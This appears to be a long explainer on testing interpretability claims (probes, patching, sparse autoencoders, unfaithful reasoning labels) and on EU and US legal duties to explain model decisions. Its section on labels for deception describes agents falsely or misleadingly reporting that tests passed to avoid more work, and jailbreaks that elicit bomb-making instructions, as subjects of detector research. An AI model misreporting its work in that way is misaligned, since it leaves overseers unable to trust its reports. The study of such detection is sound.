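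The radiologists' response to errors is more telling. When GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed the step-by-step version in 30.4% of cases and the plain version in 30.6%. Those who saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification, followed its wrong first choice in 80% of such cases. The model made its mistakes on different cases in each format, so the comparison isn't clean, but it gives little reason to think that the reasoning helped anyone spot an error. (Whether such reasoning even reflects how a language model reached its answer is a separate question.)

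### Test the explanation with an edit

Unlike the doctors in these trials, developers can edit the input, as in the tests for shortcuts. Suppose the heat maps of a pneumonia model keep highlighting the word "PORTABLE", which technicians print on X-rays taken at the bedside.

1. **State the suspected cue.** "The printed word raises the predicted risk of pneumonia." A claim that the model "looks at the corner" is too vague to test.
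2. **Predict what an edit would do, before making it.** If the claim is right, adding the word to X-rays that the model calls healthy should turn many of them into pneumonia cases, and erasing it should lower the risk. The developer should also write down what result would count against the claim.
3. **Make the edit, with a control.** The control could be a meaningless word of the same size in the same place, in case any change there upsets the model.
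4. **Compare the explanation with the result.** Check whether the images on which the map gave the word most weight are also those whose predictions changed most.

Suppose the developer edits 200 healthy-looking X-rays. If "PORTABLE" changes 120 of the predictions and the meaningless word changes 10, the model relies on "PORTABLE", as the map indicated. If "PORTABLE" changes only 12 predictions and the meaningless word changes 10, the map was probably wrong, as the maps were for the network that ignored the hospital tag. The edit can also reveal a cue that the map missed, as it would have with the blurred backgrounds.

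The change in a prediction after an edit may not match the attribution in size, even if both are correct. In the Shapley example, the fast heart had a value of 20 points, but removing it would lower the prediction by 30 points, from 60% to 30%. Removing the low blood pressure would lower it by 40. These drops total 70 points, more than the 50 divided between the two features, because each feature matters more when the other is present. A developer should therefore predict the direction of a change and which edit will matter most, but not expect the exact amounts to agree.

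## Check claims about what happens inside a model

Anyone with access to a network's weights can record its *activations*, the numbers it computes between input and output, and change them while it runs. Suppose a researcher finds a *direction* in a chatbot's activations, a weighted sum of them, that is high when the chatbot refuses a request and low when it complies. She reports that "this direction represents refusal". Like "the score finds the sickest patients", this is a claim about a construct, and the correlation alone doesn't establish it. The direction might instead track dangerous topics, which the chatbot usually refuses to discuss.

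### Four ways to look inside

A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a concept from activations. If $h$ is the list of activations at one layer, a probe for refusal usually has the form

$$P(\text{refusal} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

and the weights $w$ give the direction.

*Activation patching* is an experiment. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate it with landmarks. You run a language model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save the activations of one component. Then you run it on "The Colosseum is in", but put the saved activations in place of that component's own. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component probably matters for recalling where landmarks are. You can also patch a single direction $v$ of length 1 and leave everything else alone:

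$$h_B^{\text{patched}} = h_B + (v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B)\, v$$

A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few items from a long list. The items are called *latents*. As Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, describe it, training minimises

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x))$$

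where $x$ is the original activations, $\hat{x}$ the reconstruction, $f(x)$ how active each latent is, and $S$ a penalty for using many latents at once. Researchers then look at the texts that activate a latent and give it a name, such as "Albert Einstein".

A *circuit* is a set of components that together carry out a task. For example, GPT-2 Small, an early language model, completes "Mary and John went shopping, and John handed a drink to" with "Mary". Earlier researchers traced this to one group of components that signals the position of the repeated name and a later group that uses the signal to copy the other name.

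### Refusal on the three rungs

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) apply Pearl's ladder to refusal. They ask researchers to name the *estimand*, the exact quantity that would answer their question. For a probe, the estimand is $P(\text{refusal} \mid h)$, the probability of refusal given a layer's activations $h$. A probe that predicts refusals accurately on new prompts supports the claim that refusal can be decoded from that layer, but it doesn't show that the layer helps produce refusals. Similarly, the scanner could be decoded from the ultrasound network's representation even though the network's prediction didn't depend on the scanner.

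An edit has a different estimand, $P(\text{refusal} \mid do(h := \tilde{h}))$, where $\tilde{h}$ is the value the researcher puts in. If raising the direction makes the chatbot refuse 90% of harmless requests instead of 2%, she can claim that changing these activations changes refusals on prompts like the ones she tested. She can't yet call the direction *the* refusal mechanism, because other pathways may also produce refusals, and networks sometimes compensate through a backup pathway when someone switches a component off. She also doesn't know whether the edit would work on a new kind of *jailbreak*, a prompt written to get around refusals.

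Some uncertainty remains because the evidence can't separate certain hypotheses, which form an *equivalence class*. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, only one of them magnetised. Looking at them or weighing them won't show which is which, but a magnet will. After the probe, one such class includes "this layer helps to produce refusals" and "an earlier layer detects dangerous topics and separately affects this layer and the refusals". The edit rules out the second, but leaves both "the direction carries a judgement that the request is harmful" and "the direction makes the chatbot start with an apology, and a refusal usually follows". To separate those, the researcher could raise the direction and ask the chatbot to rate how harmful various requests are. Only the harm-judgement hypothesis predicts higher ratings.

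The third rung concerns one particular prompt. Suppose a jailbreak got the chatbot to give bomb-making instructions, and we want to know what change to its activations would have made it refuse. A researcher can run the same prompt again with the same random seed and a single edit, whereas a hospital can't repeat a patient's treatment from the same starting point. The rerun shows whether that edit would have produced a refusal. The claim that the chatbot would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful is much stronger. Testing it requires an edit that changes only recognition, and a decision about what to hold fixed. Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims about language models largely unverifiable without carefully controlled data. Even a successful edit on one prompt doesn't show what would happen on another.

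They also coded 186 claims from 50 papers about what happens inside models, and found that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. They assigned rungs to common verbs, so "encodes" could count as a causal claim even where the writers used it loosely. The count is therefore a better measure of wording than of how many findings are wrong.

### Patches that work for the wrong reason

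An edit can change the output as expected and still point to the wrong place. Makelov and colleagues show this with a network small enough to check by hand. It takes a number $x$, computes three hidden values and returns $x$ again:

$$h = (x,\, 0,\, x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3$$

The third value carries the signal. The first also equals $x$ but is disconnected from the output. The second could affect the output but is dormant because it is always zero.

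If we run the network on 3 and patch in activations from a run on 5, along the direction halfway between the first two values, the activations change from (3, 0, 3) to (4, 1, 3). The output becomes 2 × 1 + 3 = 5, the same as if we had patched the third value. A researcher might conclude that the direction carries $x$ to the output, although neither of its two values does so in normal use, and patching either one alone would not change the output. The patch works because the disconnected value differs between the runs, and patching along this direction turns that difference into a change in the dormant value.

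The same thing can happen in a real model. Makelov and colleagues searched GPT-2 Small for a direction that signals which name came first in the sentence about Mary and John. They searched one part of layer 8, where earlier work had found no significant contribution, and the *residual stream* just after that layer. The residual stream is a running total to which every layer adds its output. They measured the percentage by which each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. At 100% the preference is gone, and above 100% the model tends to favour the wrong name.

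| What they patched | Layer 8 | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All activations at that place | −8% | 123.6% |

Most of the 46.7% reduction in log odds vanished without the disconnected part, and patching the whole layer made the model favour the right name slightly more. The reduction had looked like a real finding because it would bring the typical odds in favour of the right name from about 33 to 1 down to about 6 to 1. Such a layer has many disconnected directions because it turns 3,072 internal values into 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of the dimensions can't affect the output. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after they replaced the layer's weights with random numbers.

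The residual stream direction passed the same test. It has no strictly disconnected part, so the researchers instead removed the part that does not affect the main name-copying components, and the patch still worked. The method can therefore find a real signal, provided researchers check where its effect comes from.

The word "illusion" is open to some dispute. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the labels in the tiny network depend on the choice of coordinates. If you rotate the three hidden values, the diagonal direction becomes the one that carries the signal. In GPT-2, a similar rotation would have to mix the contents of different components, which is less natural. The layer might also contain two real signals that normally cancel out. Makelov and colleagues think this is unlikely, because their results suggest that nearly every such layer between two communicating components would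 need such a pair.

### Features that depend on the autoencoder

Researchers hoped that a large enough sparse autoencoder would find the model's own basic concepts and represent each with one latent. Leask and colleagues tested this by comparing autoencoders of different sizes trained on the same activations from GPT-2 Small. Of the 1,536 latents in one autoencoder, 657 (43%) had no close match in a smaller one with 768 latents. One of these unmatched latents was for the phrase "make sure". Adding unmatched latents to the smaller autoencoder generally improved its reconstructions, and adding all of them reduced the error by almost 10%, so the smaller autoencoder had missed some information.

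Bigger autoencoders have the opposite problem, which is that they combine concepts. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small autoencoder might have six latents and use two of them for a blue square. A larger one might have nine, one for each combination, and use only one. Training penalises the use of several latents, so it favours the second solution, although "blue square" is no more basic than "blue". Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations in GPT-2 by training another autoencoder on the latents of a large one. It split the Einstein latent into parts that included scientists, famous people and Germany. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

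Two autoencoders of the same size had close matches for 94% of their latents, so latents are not arbitrary. However, the cut-off for a close match was a judgement, and the study covered only two fairly small models. Even so, "the model has a feature for Einstein" should be "an autoencoder of this size has a feature for Einstein". Negative findings need even more care, because if no latent seems to stand for deception, the autoencoder may have missed it or spread it over several latents.

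### Random networks as a baseline

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that appeared to respond to the people's emotions. The researchers had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests, so some matched by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has a similar problem. Probes, sparse autoencoders and circuit searches have all produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

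Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on a family of language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. They scored the latents with a common automated method:

1. A language model reads texts that activate a latent and writes a description of what they have in common.
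2. It then gets new examples with some words marked, and uses the description to judge whether the marked words are the ones that activate the latent.
3. The AUROC of its judgements is the interpretability score.

In many settings, the scores for trained and random models were similar. The gap was wider in the smallest models, and earlier work on a one-layer model had also found a clear difference. When Heap and colleagues ran a control in which each word entered the model as new random numbers every time it appeared, scores fell nearly to chance. In the ordinary random models, each word always enters as the same numbers, so a latent can respond to "Tuesday" and a language model can easily describe that latent.

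The descriptions were accurate in that sense, but they described the text rather than anything the network had learned. Another measure did distinguish trained models from random ones. In trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as expected for more abstract concepts, while in random models they still responded to only one or a few. The score doesn't account for this difference, so it isn't good evidence of learned computation.

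*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends repeating every analysis on a randomised copy of the network. Suppose a probe for positive film reviews gets 88% right on the trained model and 80% on the random copy. Most of its success then comes from information already in the words, and only eight points can be credited to training. In a test on probes, this kind of comparison removed some false discoveries and greatly shrank others. A different baseline, such as a partly trained copy, can show when in training a concept becomes easier to decode.

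Random baselines don't help when a trained network has several good explanations. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks on simple logical functions and kept them small enough to list every candidate explanation. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, such exhaustive studies find many explanations that fit but contradict each other. The paper recommends allowing only simpler explanations for probes and autoencoders, and using more targeted interventions when the network itself contains several pathways that could each produce the behaviour.

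### Whether papers state their assumptions

Each of these methods supports a causal claim only under certain assumptions. For the GPT-2 circuit, these include that the circuit contains every pathway involved and that patching doesn't activate a pathway that is normally inactive. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) want every paper that makes a causal claim to list its assumptions, test at least one, and explain what would change if the assumptions were false. They report that none of 30 papers had a section devoted to this.

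That number is weaker evidence than it seems. The coders of the 30 papers saw only titles, abstracts and details such as the venue, so they couldn't have found a section in the body of a paper. A smaller audit searched the main text of ten papers. It also found no such section, but six of the ten discussed some of their assumptions. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately rather than at random, and a single person coded the ten.

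Lin and Liu also counted the papers that offered a performance score as support for a causal claim without saying why the score would support it. They found 19 of the 30 under a strict rule and 26 under a looser one. The two coders agreed 57% of the time on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions, for a kappa of only 0.26. Lin and Liu interpret the disagreement as a sign that papers state their assumptions unclearly. It could equally mean that the coding rules were unclear or that abstracts contain too little information to judge.

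### Judging a method by its use

Many researchers would say that claims about a model's internals don't need checking if the method works. Joshi and colleagues discuss a version of this view from Nanda and colleagues (2025), who propose choosing practical test tasks where success would mean progress towards the real goal. If a probe catches harmful requests, a company can use it as a filter without settling what the probe's direction represents. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also treats explanations as useful models rather than discoveries of the one true algorithm, but it still calls for testing them against alternatives.

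Joshi and colleagues argue that success on a test task is informative only if it rules out explanations under which a method would pass the test but fail at its goal. Researchers have found that probes built on sparse autoencoders do badly on new kinds of data, and that a model whose factual knowledge has been edited can return to its old answer when someone rephrases the question. Two probes might each catch 95% of harmful requests in today's traffic, one by tracking harm and the other by tracking a list of dangerous topics. They would be equally good filters today, but only the first is likely to catch a scam that involves no topic on the list.

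Which side is right depends on whether anyone can test the use directly. A company that checks a fresh sample of flagged and unflagged requests every week will notice when its filter gets worse, so it can manage without a theory. A developer who wants to claim that a model will refuse jailbreaks nobody has invented yet has no sample to check, so that claim depends on what the evidence rules out. Joshi and colleagues also point out that some uses require more precise identification than others. A classifier works equally well with any set of coordinates that keeps the two classes separable, while an edit to a single fact needs the coordinate for that fact and no other.

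### Labels for unfaithful reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. The reasoning is *faithful* if it produced the answer, and *unfaithful* if the model reached the answer some other way. Someone who reads the reasoning to decide whether to trust a model needs to know whether it is faithful, but no record contains the true label.

*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) compared three substitutes. The first was human judgement, from a benchmark in which annotators had marked 340 of about 1,300 pieces of reasoning as unfaithful. That is too few to train many detectors, so researchers often construct more unfaithful examples.

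- **Instructed examples.** A model gets a maths problem along with the correct answer and an instruction to justify that answer. The comparison examples are problems that it solved correctly without help.
- **Hinted examples.** A model first gets a problem wrong. It then sees the problem again with a hint, such as "I think the answer is B", where B is correct. The example counts as unfaithful if the model switches to B and its reasoning never mentions the hint.

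Angdembay and colleagues trained probes on each kind of constructed example. The instructed ones were the easiest to detect, and probes beat chance on them in all seven models tested. The researchers then used the probes on the human-annotated cases, separately for wrong and right answers. These are the AUROCs, averaged over the layers of two models:

| Probe trained on | Model | Unfaithful, wrong answer | Unfaithful, right answer |
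|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed examples | Llama 3.1 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Hinted examples | Llama 3.1 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Hinted examples | Qwen 2.5 | 0.48 | 0.43 |

Only the 0.62 was significantly better than chance. A probe given only the question did not transfer, so the hinted probe had probably not just learned to recognise hard problems. When the hinted examples came from logic questions instead of maths, the result reversed, and the probe transferred in Qwen but not in Llama. Angdembay and colleagues treat that result as exploratory. The evidence of transfer is therefore modest for hinted examples, and there is no sign of it for instructed ones. Yet a developer who tested the detector only on more instructed examples would have thought it a success. A model told to justify an answer may well differ from one that rationalises without being told to.

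The hinted labels also have errors. When the researchers had the models retry the problems without a hint, the models solved 59% of them, so some of the switches may have been due to luck rather than the hint.

Human labels are doubtful too, because annotators see only the text and have to guess at the process behind it. Of the cases they marked unfaithful, 69% had wrong answers. Simply knowing that an answer was wrong predicted the human label with an AUROC of 0.70, as well as or better than any of the purpose-built formulas. A language model acting as a judge reached 0.78 overall, but only 0.68 among wrong answers, compared with 0.83 among right ones. The annotators could probably tell which answers were wrong, and may have treated a bad answer as a sign of bad faith. (The benchmark's documentation had also confused its codes for right and wrong answers. Angdembay and colleagues recomputed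 them from the data, which is a sensible precaution with any borrowed labels.)

One popular formula deletes steps from the reasoning and measures how much the model's confidence in its answer changes, on the theory that the answer depends on the reasoning if the reasoning is faithful. Its AUROC against the human labels was 0.35, which is worse than chance. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that can really solve a problem will recover from a missing step, while one that is justifying a given answer can't. They conclude that the formula measures how much the answer depends on the text rather than faithfulness. But one could argue that if the model would have given the same answer without the text, the text didn't produce the answer, and the annotators were wrong to call the text faithful. More data wouldn't settle this disagreement, because the two sides define "faithful" differently.

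### Labels for deception

Deception raises the same difficulty in a sharper form, since a lie and an honest mistake can be the same sentence. Developers who want to train a detector need examples with known labels, and the cheapest way to get them is to tell a model to lie. If it obediently says that Rome is the capital of France, the statement is certainly false, and its other answers can serve as honest examples. But these lies differ from honest answers in more than one way:

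| | False statement | Told to say it | Misleads someone for a purpose of its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie on instruction | Yes | Yes | No |
| Villain's lie in a story the user requested | Yes | Yes | No |
| Honest mistake | Yes | No | No |
| Agent falsely reports that its tests passed, to avoid more work | Yes | No | Yes |
| Agent gives a true but misleading report, for the same reason | No | No | Yes |

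The last two rows are strategic deception, the kind developers worry about most. The third column doesn't vary in a training set of instructed lies, so a probe trained on that set can't learn from it. The probe might instead learn the second column, and so flag the villain and miss both agents, or learn the first, and so flag honest mistakes and miss the misleading truth. Either way, its AUROC on new instructed lies could be close to 1. To find out what the probe tracks, developers need to test its discriminant validity with cases from every row.

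The unfaithful-reasoning results give this worry some empirical support, though they don't prove that deception probes fail in the same way. Angdembay and colleagues also cite a more relevant 2025 study by Kirch and colleagues, which found that probes did worse when the setting changed or when they had been trained on *off-policy* examples, meaning responses that differ from what the model would have written on its own. Kirch and colleagues predicted that current deception probes may fail when developers use them to monitor a model's natural behaviour.

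Better labels could come from an experiment, as the hinted ones did. Suppose a coding agent's tests have failed, and developers ask it for the result 200 times. In 100 runs, admitting failure has no consequences, and the agent gives a false report twice. In the other 100, chosen at random, admitting failure means starting again, and it gives a false report 40 times. The incentive therefore added about 38 false reports. If the incentive never prevented a false report, it caused about 95% of the 40, though nobody can tell which ones.

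Those reports resemble strategic deception much more closely than an instructed lie does, because nobody asked for them. To support calling them strategic deception, the developers would have to check that the agent could tell that the tests had failed, for instance by asking it to summarise the test log in both conditions. The incentive might also have changed the result by making the prompt longer or more confusing, so they would want a third condition with an equally long prompt and no reason to lie. Even then, the experiment would show only that the incentive caused false reports. Calling them intentional would take a further argument, and until someone makes it, a detector trained on these reports should be labelled "false reports under an incentive".

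## Meet legal and regulatory demands for interpretability

Laws in Europe and the United States mostly require narrower things than construct validity, such as an accuracy figure or the reasons for a decision. A company can meet several of these requirements with a model that measures the wrong thing.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets detailed requirements for high-risk systems, including software that screens job applicants, assesses creditworthiness or forms part of a medical device. Article 13 of the European Commission's text requires the developer to give users instructions that state the system's intended purpose, its accuracy, the metrics used, and any known circumstances that could change that accuracy. Under Article 15, the accuracy must also be "appropriate" and stay consistent throughout the system's life. A held-out test can supply most of this. A lender could declare an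 AUROC of 0.80 for predicting late payments and give the purpose as "assessing creditworthiness", without showing that predicting late payments is a valid measure of creditworthiness.

Article 10, on data, comes closer to addressing construct validity. Developers must manage how they label their data, look for biases, and state their assumptions about what the data are meant to measure. If a developer wrote "we assume that cost measures need", an inspector could at least challenge that assumption. But the article doesn't specify what evidence would be enough to justify it.

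Article 15 also covers feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs, but only for systems that continue to learn after release. The survival model in the earlier example caused harm without any further learning, by leading a hospital to withhold treatment from patients who benefited from it. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies further legal shortcomings in the article's robustness rules.

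*Article 14* requires that the people who oversee a system can interpret its output correctly, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and override it. It doesn't require testing whether they notice wrong outputs, and heat maps did little to help doctors notice them.

*Article 86* gives some people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers most uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit and recruitment. It generally excludes medical devices, which come under Annex I.

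Most of these duties don't apply yet. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a July 2026 amendment moved the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. Legislators chose fixed dates instead of waiting for technical standards, so companies should not count on another extension. A system in use before the relevant date falls under the Act only if its design later changes significantly, though systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A bank's existing loan model could therefore remain exempt from these duties for years.

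The start date of Article 86 is less clear. The amended timetable in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it should apply from the general date of 2 August 2026. But the postponed sections include the rules that define "high-risk", so a lender could argue that nobody can use the Article 86 right until those rules apply.

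### The right to an explanation of a score

Europeans already have a similar right under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. The GDPR right covers fully automated decisions, while Article 86 also covers decisions a person makes based on a system's output. According to a commentary from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, Article 86 may have limited practical effect because the GDPR right overshadows it.

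In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union set out what the GDPR right requires. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. When she asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached that result, the company told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The score it sent her showed very good credit standing, which contradicted the refusal.

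The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different. If the company claims that part of the explanation is a trade secret, it must give that part to a regulator or court, which decides how much she may see.

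The words "actually applied" require a faithful explanation, so a plausible account of the score is not enough if the model worked differently. To make this possible to check, an expert appointed by the Austrian court had wanted the company to disclose the formula, the value it gave each factor, and a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers. The Court did not adopt that list as a general minimum. Even the full list would show only that the company applied its rule consistently, not that people with low scores fail to pay their phone bills.

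### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Since the 1970s, American law has required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a refused applicant can get a statement of the specific principal reasons. A statement that the applicant did not reach the qualifying score is not specific enough. According to the official commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant, and the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against them.

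The commentary allows different methods of choosing the reasons, and they can give different answers. Suppose a scorecard gives an applicant 30 points for income and 20 for payment history. Applicants who only just passed averaged 45 and 40, so her larger shortfall against them is in payment history (20 points, versus 15 for income). All applicants averaged 50 and 30, so her larger shortfall against that average is in income (20 points, versus 10 for payment history). Both results describe the scorecard accurately, so a lender should say what it compared her with, as with Shapley values.

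Regulation B also requires a lender that includes age in a scoring system to validate the system with accepted statistical methods and revalidate it periodically. This validation provides useful evidence that the system predicts the lender's chosen outcome, but the lender need not include any of that evidence in the explanation it gives the applicant.

### A true explanation of the wrong measurement

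A lender might want to avoid loans that people never repay, but record a borrower as "bad" if she paid more than 30 days late at least once in the first year, because it can observe that outcome sooner.

| | Borrowers | Paid late at least once | Never repaid in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular income | 1,000 | 100 (10%) | 40 (4%) |
| Irregular income | 1,000 | 300 (30%) | 40 (4%) |

The lender trains a readable model to predict late payment and refuses anyone with a predicted risk above 20%. A freelance designer applies, and the model predicts a 30% risk. The lender tells her that it refused the loan because her income is irregular, and that with a regular income her predicted risk would have been 10%.

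This explanation describes the model accurately. Changing her entry from "irregular" to "regular" would make the model approve her. But freelancers in the records repaid in full as often as everyone else. They paid late, perhaps because their own clients did. A lender that lost money on every late payment might have a reason to refuse her, but this one wanted to avoid unpaid loans, and the model measures the wrong thing for that purpose. Neither the explanation nor a held-out test on late payments would reveal this. The lender would have to compare the scores with the last column.

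Suppose it does so, and retrains the model on loans that were never repaid. Of the 1,500 borrowers with a savings account, 30 (2%) failed to repay. Of the 500 without one, 50 (10%) failed to repay. The lender now refuses anyone whose predicted risk of not repaying is above 5%, so it refuses the designer again because she has no savings account. She then opens one, deposits €1 and gets the loan.

If the account predicts repayment only because people with money to spare tend to have one, opening it does nothing for her ability to repay. Let $f$ be the model's predicted risk, $A$ the account and $Y$ a failure to repay. Then

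$$f(A = 1) - f(A = 0) = -8 \text{ points}$$

$$P(Y \mid do(A = 1)) - P(Y \mid do(A = 0)) = 0$$

The Court's suggested explanation would give her the first line, but she and the lender need to know the second if they want her to become a safer borrower. If 500 applicants without savings followed the same advice, the lender would expect 10 unpaid loans and get 50. To find out whether accounts help people repay, the lender could offer them to a random half of its new borrowers.

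The explanation could still help the designer get a mistake corrected, such as a savings account missing from the lender's file. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations under Article 86 must let people challenge decisions effectively. She could do that for a wrong entry about herself, but to challenge the choice of late payment as a target, she would need the records of many other borrowers, which neither law gives her.

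### Medical software and bank models

American law regulates some medical software less strictly if a doctor can check the basis for its recommendations. A 2016 statute excludes certain decision-support software from the definition of a medical device, and the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency applies the exclusion. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) reports that one condition is that a health professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation and need not rely primarily on the recommendation. Frier Levitt, a law firm, reports that to meet this condition the FDA recommends naming the intended use, the patient population and the required inputs, and describing in plain language how the developer built and validated the algorithm.

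A developer who meets all the conditions doesn't need FDA clearance, so the doctor's review partly replaces outside validation. That is reasonable for software that matches a patient to a published guideline, which the doctor can read. It is much less reasonable for a model that weighs hundreds of measurements, because the doctor can see that the model used creatinine but can't tell whether it was weighted correctly. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports the FDA's position that software for time-critical decisions might not allow independent review at all. A sepsis alarm would seem to qualify, although Covington notes that the FDA has not defined "time-critical" and that the guidance doesn't address AI.

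Software that analyses medical images can't use the exclusion. In a non-binding draft from January 2025, the FDA proposed more demanding recommendations for AI-enabled devices. It asked developers to describe how they established the reference labels, including how much the clinicians who made them disagreed, and to report performance on independent data and in subgroups. These recommendations address label quality far more directly than any duty to explain.

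Banks work under guidance on *model risk*, the risk of losses from a wrong or misused model. In April 2026 the American bank regulators replaced the version they had used since 2011. They expect the new version, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. According to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, the core parts of the new guidance include model development, validation and monitoring, and it covers ordinary AI models but not generative or agentic ones. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) reports that the regulators also withdrew a 1997 guide to examining credit scoring models.

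This guidance offers the most natural way to question the designer's lender, because a validator inside the bank has the records of all its borrowers and can ask why late payment stands in for loss. But the guidance has limited force. KPMG's *Model Risk Management Revised Interagency Guidance* (2026) reports that regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, only where poor risk management is linked to unsafe practices or a breach of law. A lender that refuses good customers because of a poorly chosen target loses some profit, but a bank examiner may not consider that unsafe.

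| Duty | What the organisation must show | What can remain untested |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 10 | How it labelled the data, and what it assumes they measure | Whether the assumptions are right |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 15 | Intended purpose, accuracy and metrics | Whether the target fits the purpose; the effect of using the system |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Staff can interpret and override the output | Whether staff notice errors |
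| AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Target choice, label quality, causal effects |
| GDPR right to an explanation | How the person's data led to the result | Target choice, label quality, causal effects |
| US credit refusals | The specific principal reasons | Target choice, label quality, causal effects |
| FDA exclusion for decision support | A doctor can review the basis for a recommendation | Label quality; whether doctors catch errors; the effect on patients |
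| US bank guidance | Validation and monitoring in proportion to risk | The effect of decisions on borrowers |

None of these duties requires an experiment on what happens to people when someone acts on the model.

### Whether the law should require interpretable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that a post hoc explanation can't be completely faithful to the original model, because if it were, the model would be unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong about the other 10%, and the reader doesn't know which cases those are. She proposes going further than the present rules by barring black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A milder version would require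 sellers of black boxes to report how accurate an interpretable alternative was.

One of her examples is a rule for predicting re-arrest within two years, learned from data from the same Florida county as the COMPAS records. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three, and no arrest for everyone else. It was about as accurate as COMPAS, a secret formula that may draw on a long questionnaire. A defendant can check the rule against his own record in a minute, whereas a typing error in the questionnaire might go unnoticed. His lawyer can see that the rule counts his age and sex against him, and ask the judge whether that is acceptable.

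But the rule predicts re-arrest, which depends partly on where the police look, and a reader can't learn this from its three short lines. Interpretability helps people understand how a model uses its inputs but not what the labels mean, although a judge who can read the whole rule may be more likely to ask about them.

The philosopher Alex John London rejects requiring interpretability in medicine in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium steadies people's moods. Medical theories that explained a great deal have often turned out to be false. London therefore thinks that evidence that a system is accurate and reliable in a particular use protects patients better than an account of how it works. He also warns that people may mistake a transparent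 model's associations for causes.

This argument is right about what should count most, but AI developers would find it hard to meet the standard set for drugs. Regulators now expect trials before they approve a drug, and few predictive models have had a trial like the Taiwanese one of heart warnings. A model's inputs also depend on each hospital's scanners, forms and habits, whereas a drug's chemistry is the same everywhere. If a hospital can't test a model repeatedly, it has more reason to want an interpretable one.

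Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) reach a similar conclusion about post hoc methods in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*. A doctor reading a heat map has to guess what the model responded to in the highlighted area, and doctors tend to guess in the model's favour. Ghassemi and colleagues recommend thorough internal and external validation instead, and see explanations as more useful to developers auditing a model than to a doctor treating one patient. Rudin distrusts post hoc explanations for much the same reasons. They disagree mainly about what to do when the accurate model is a black box. Rudin wants more effort to find a readable model, while Ghassemi and colleagues want better tests of the existing one.

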